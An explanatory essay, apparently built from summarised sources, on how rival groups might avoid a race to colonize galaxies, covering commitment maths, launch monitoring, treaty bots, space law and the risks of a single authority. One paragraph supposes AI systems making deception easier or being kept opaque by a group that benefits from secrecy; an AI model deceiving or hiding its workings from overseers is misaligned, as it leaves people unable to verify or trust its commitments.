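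Rivals have to agree before launch, because a radio order to turn back works only if the probe is programmed to obey it. They could still settle the details during the catch-up window if every probe already carried instructions to follow a joint decision. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, if groups rush to settle space separately, it could become far harder to agree on anything, such as banning a powerful weapon or pausing to think.

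### When a promise to wait is stable

Suppose that two equal groups promise to wait, prepare well and then split the galaxies evenly. The galaxies are worth 100 points in total if the groups prepare well, and 100h if they hurry. If both groups keep the promise, each gets 50. If both break it, each gets 50h. If one launches in secret, the other notices in time with probability d and launches too, which again gives each 50h. If the other doesn't notice, the cheat takes everything. A cheat can therefore expect

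100h(1 − d) + 50hd = 50h(2 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good if this is no more than 50, which means

d ≥ 2 − 1/h.

| Value of a hurried galaxy compared with a well-prepared one (h) | Chance of noticing a secret launch in time that keeps the promise stable (d) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 99% |

Each group must also trust the other somewhat. If h is 80% and d is 90%, a group does better by waiting only if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to keep the promise. If each expects the other to break it, both launch, and neither can do better by waiting alone.

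Groups that expect to learn a lot by waiting need little monitoring. A group already certain of its aims gains little from waiting, so its rivals would have to watch it closely. A group with locust-like values might keep an agreement not to race only under perfect monitoring.

How soon a group must notice a rival's launch depends on how advanced probes are. While probes are still improving, the group may have thousands of years to send a faster one toward a distant galaxy. Once probes have reached top speed, it has perhaps a year to respond, because a lead of weeks secures little but a lead of five years could be enough to hold a colony. To launch that quickly, it would need launchers standing ready. But those launchers would also let it cheat at short notice, and a treaty that banned them would leave a side that complied unable to respond.

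### Watching for launches

Monitoring is easiest at the start, when every rival is still in one solar system and few have enough power to launch a fast probe. Launching a 5-kilogram probe at 0.99c would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three days, including the energy the launcher wastes. Inspectors could watch the few power sources large enough to do this. Slower probes would be easier to hide, but faster ones could overtake them.

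Agreeing not to race becomes much harder once rivals own parts of a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter plan uses only 2.3 hours of a whole swarm's output. A rival who cheated by spreading the launches over ten years would use one part in 38,000 of the swarm's power, which inspectors could easily miss. The probes would weigh about 800 million tonnes in total, so inspectors might do better to look for the factories.

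### Dividing the targets

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing ground into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. Assadi takes the example from Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people often manage a commons without a government or private owners. The fishers could police the system themselves because a boat in the wrong spot was in plain view of the fishers whose turn it was.

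Rivals could also draw lots for galaxies, but the winner of a galaxy might not discover an intruder until landing there, perhaps a billion years after anyone could have stopped the intruder. Two equal groups could instead each take half the sky. Once they were far enough apart, cosmic expansion would prevent either from ever reaching the other's frontier.

This division is most vulnerable at launch. Suppose both groups send the same number of probes at top speed, and chance decides who lands first. One group aims all its probes at its own half of the sky, while the other secretly spreads its probes evenly over both halves. In the honest group's half, the cheat has half as many probes per target as the honest group, so it wins a third of the targets there. It also wins every target in its own half, which gives it two thirds of the total. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check where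 every probe was aimed, or the groups would have to launch together.

### Building the treaty into machines

Assadi discusses "treaty bots", an idea from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which rivals jointly build robots that enforce an agreement. To colonize space, the rivals might build one wave of probes that claims every galaxy and divides each one on agreed terms. This would work only if both sides trusted the shared design and neither launched a wave of its own.

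Even experts find it difficult to trust a shared design. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write malicious code that looks harmless to expert readers. In 2015 the task was to write a program that could corrupt a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winner's program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Reliable copying would preserve a treaty's terms as a probe spreads, but it would also carry a hidden flaw like this into every galaxy. The treaty also would not bind anyone outside it, including any alien civilization the probes met.

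Another proposal, which the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues made for climate treaties, is that each country pays a large deposit in advance and loses it if it breaks the rules. In the example with h at 80%, suppose the chance of noticing a secret launch is only 50%. A cheat then expects 60 points instead of 50. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to be worth 20 points, a fifth of the value of all the reachable galaxies. Nothing in the Solar System is worth that much to a group that values galaxies in proportion to their number. People with ordinary wants might care more about losing their home than about winning distant galaxies, so a deposit could restrain them.

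AI systems might be better at keeping promises. If each could read the other's code and change its own, it could prove that it would keep an agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act together like a single agent. Assadi isn't convinced, because if advanced AI resembles today's neural networks, it may understand its own code no better than we understand our brains. Future technology could also make deception easier. Assadi allows that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, but a group that benefited from secrecy would have a reason not to let its AI do so.

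### One authority

The more groups that can launch, the more likely it is that one of them will break a promise not to race. If each group independently has a 99% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for ten groups and 37% for a hundred. A single authority with a monopoly on force could forbid launches, but Assadi notes that nothing like it exists now. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can offer or withhold help with nuclear power, but they cannot use force against a state that defies them. A world government could come about by consent or conquest, but it would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have prevented competition for only a small part of the future.

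An authority set up to delay colonization would also have to stop every group from escaping into space. Armstrong and colleagues assume that future groups can turn any new resources into more factories, so a small group that escaped could soon become large. The surest way to stop such groups is to expand everywhere first, so the authority could end up launching the probes itself.

A government would then lose control of its own settlers. Kevin Kohler argues in the essay *Cosmic anarchy and its consequences* that no government in the Solar System could govern distant settlements. A forum post for the research group Arb Research finds this argument powerful but not conclusive, and puts the limit of control at the nearest few stars at most. The post suggests that a government might therefore prefer to send machines that collect resources and ship them home without founding a settlement.

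Shipping would use up much of what the machines collected. Accelerating a cargo of hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes energy equal to about 0.5% of its mass, and stopping it could take as much again, while fusing the hydrogen would release only about 0.7%. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the trip takes very little energy, but a cargo from ten light years away takes a thousand years to arrive. One reader objected that a government able to lock in its settlers' values would have less need to govern them, and the post's author agreed.

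### What space law covers

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 112 states had ratified by March 2023, including every spacefaring nation (Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, *The Artemis Accords*, 2023). The treaty lets all states explore and use space but bans them from appropriating any part of it, including by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation". Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorize and supervise them. The ban has no stated outer limit, so it seems to apply to other galaxies as well as the Moon. Any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

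Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers mined material. The United States maintains that taking ore from an asteroid is a lawful use of space and does not appropriate the asteroid. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract. Critics distinguish using space from exploiting it commercially, and point to the 1979 Moon Agreement, which allows exploitation only under an international system that shares the benefits fairly. The agreement had only 18 parties in March 2023, none of them a spacefaring nation, and Saudi Arabia had already given notice that it would leave.

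The Artemis Accords support the American view. NASA and seven other space agencies signed them in October 2020, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also plan "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid interfering, and critics worry that these could become territorial claims in practice. The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty, and they cover only civil space agencies' activities on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, and in some nearby orbits and routes. US law prevents China from joining, and China and Russia have their own lunar programme with separate rules.

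None of these agreements settles who may send a self-copying probe to another star, how many stars a group may use, or how anyone would enforce a rule there. It is also unclear whether building a Dyson swarm would count as appropriating the Sun. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the owner of an object built on a celestial body keeps it, but no court has decided whether that would include an asteroid that machines had turned entirely into more machines. The treaty gives states a right to visit one another's stations on celestial bodies, but the collectors of a Dyson swarm would orbit freely instead of sitting on one. States that peacefully divided the galaxies among themselves would also be appropriating them, so they would first have to change the treaty's ban on appropriation.

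### Limits that expire

MacAskill proposes that new space laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System or claims to resources there. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because governments don't expect to expand rapidly into space in the next few decades. 80,000 Hours adds that countries may find it easier to be generous about the distant future, since no country can count on surviving to enjoy the gains, but concedes that this may not hold in practice. The argument is also weaker if AI makes those gains available within the lifetimes of current leaders.

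Some of MacAskill's proposed limits would apply only once certain conditions are met, such as AI beginning to improve itself rapidly or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Others would lapse unless governments renewed them. He credits temporary terms with helping to bring countries other than the United States into Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. After five years its members started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later.

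If a limit had an expiry date and the first arrival still took the target, each group would want its probes ready by that date and would be tempted to launch just before it, like the firms that keep buying earlier to get ahead of each other. Governments would have to agree on what came next well before the limit ended.

MacAskill also suggests that countries make small, repeated pledges, such as to build only a certain number of power stations each year. Each country could check that its rival had kept this year's pledge before making next year's. This suits the industrial build-up before a race, which takes years and is hard to hide, but not the launch itself, because a country may need to cheat successfully only once.

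The long reflection, which Ord recommends before humanity spreads to the stars, would need a much longer agreement. By his figures, waiting 10,000 years would put only about 30,000 galaxies out of reach. But an agreement with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year would have a 99% chance of lasting ten years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. If AI systems could complete the reflection in a few weeks, the agreement would be far easier to sustain.

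### The danger of central control

An authority strong enough to stop a race might also be strong enough to make bad rule permanent. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers a global totalitarian state the worst outcome for human freedom. Its rulers would have no better-run country to compare themselves with and no rival to fall behind, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. Stagnation might even make them more secure. A ban on leaving the Solar System would remove the last place beyond their reach. MacAskill sees a similar danger in putting one country or project so far ahead of its rivals that it can slow down without being overtaken.

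He would spread power among several companies in the leading country, among allied democracies, or across a global project. His expiry clauses would also help, because rulers would have to seek consent again to keep their powers. But these safeguards work only while someone outside the authority can still refuse. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler could ignore the expiry date.

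A narrower authority would need less power. An agency that inspected only large power sources and launchers would have little reason to watch what people said or read. Such inspections might be enough while fast probes still need a noticeable share of the world's energy, but not once many groups had parts of a Dyson swarm, because inspectors would then have to track almost everything those groups built.

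Assadi thinks encouraging separate states to cooperate may be more promising than promoting a world government, and names strong defence as a third way to escape competition. If each group can defend what it has, it can ignore its rivals and live as it likes, as the people of the Andaman Islands did before ships could reach them. In space, strong defence would protect a group's home but not its share of the unclaimed galaxies. It would encourage a race, because the first group to arrive could keep what it took.

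Assadi argues that competition will decide the future if none of the three safeguards exists. For example, someone who gave each safeguard a 60% chance of appearing if the others had failed would still have to put the chance that all three are missing at 6% or more. Assadi warns that efforts to prevent this may achieve little, because if competition has shaped most of history, it may also defeat deliberate attempts to control it.
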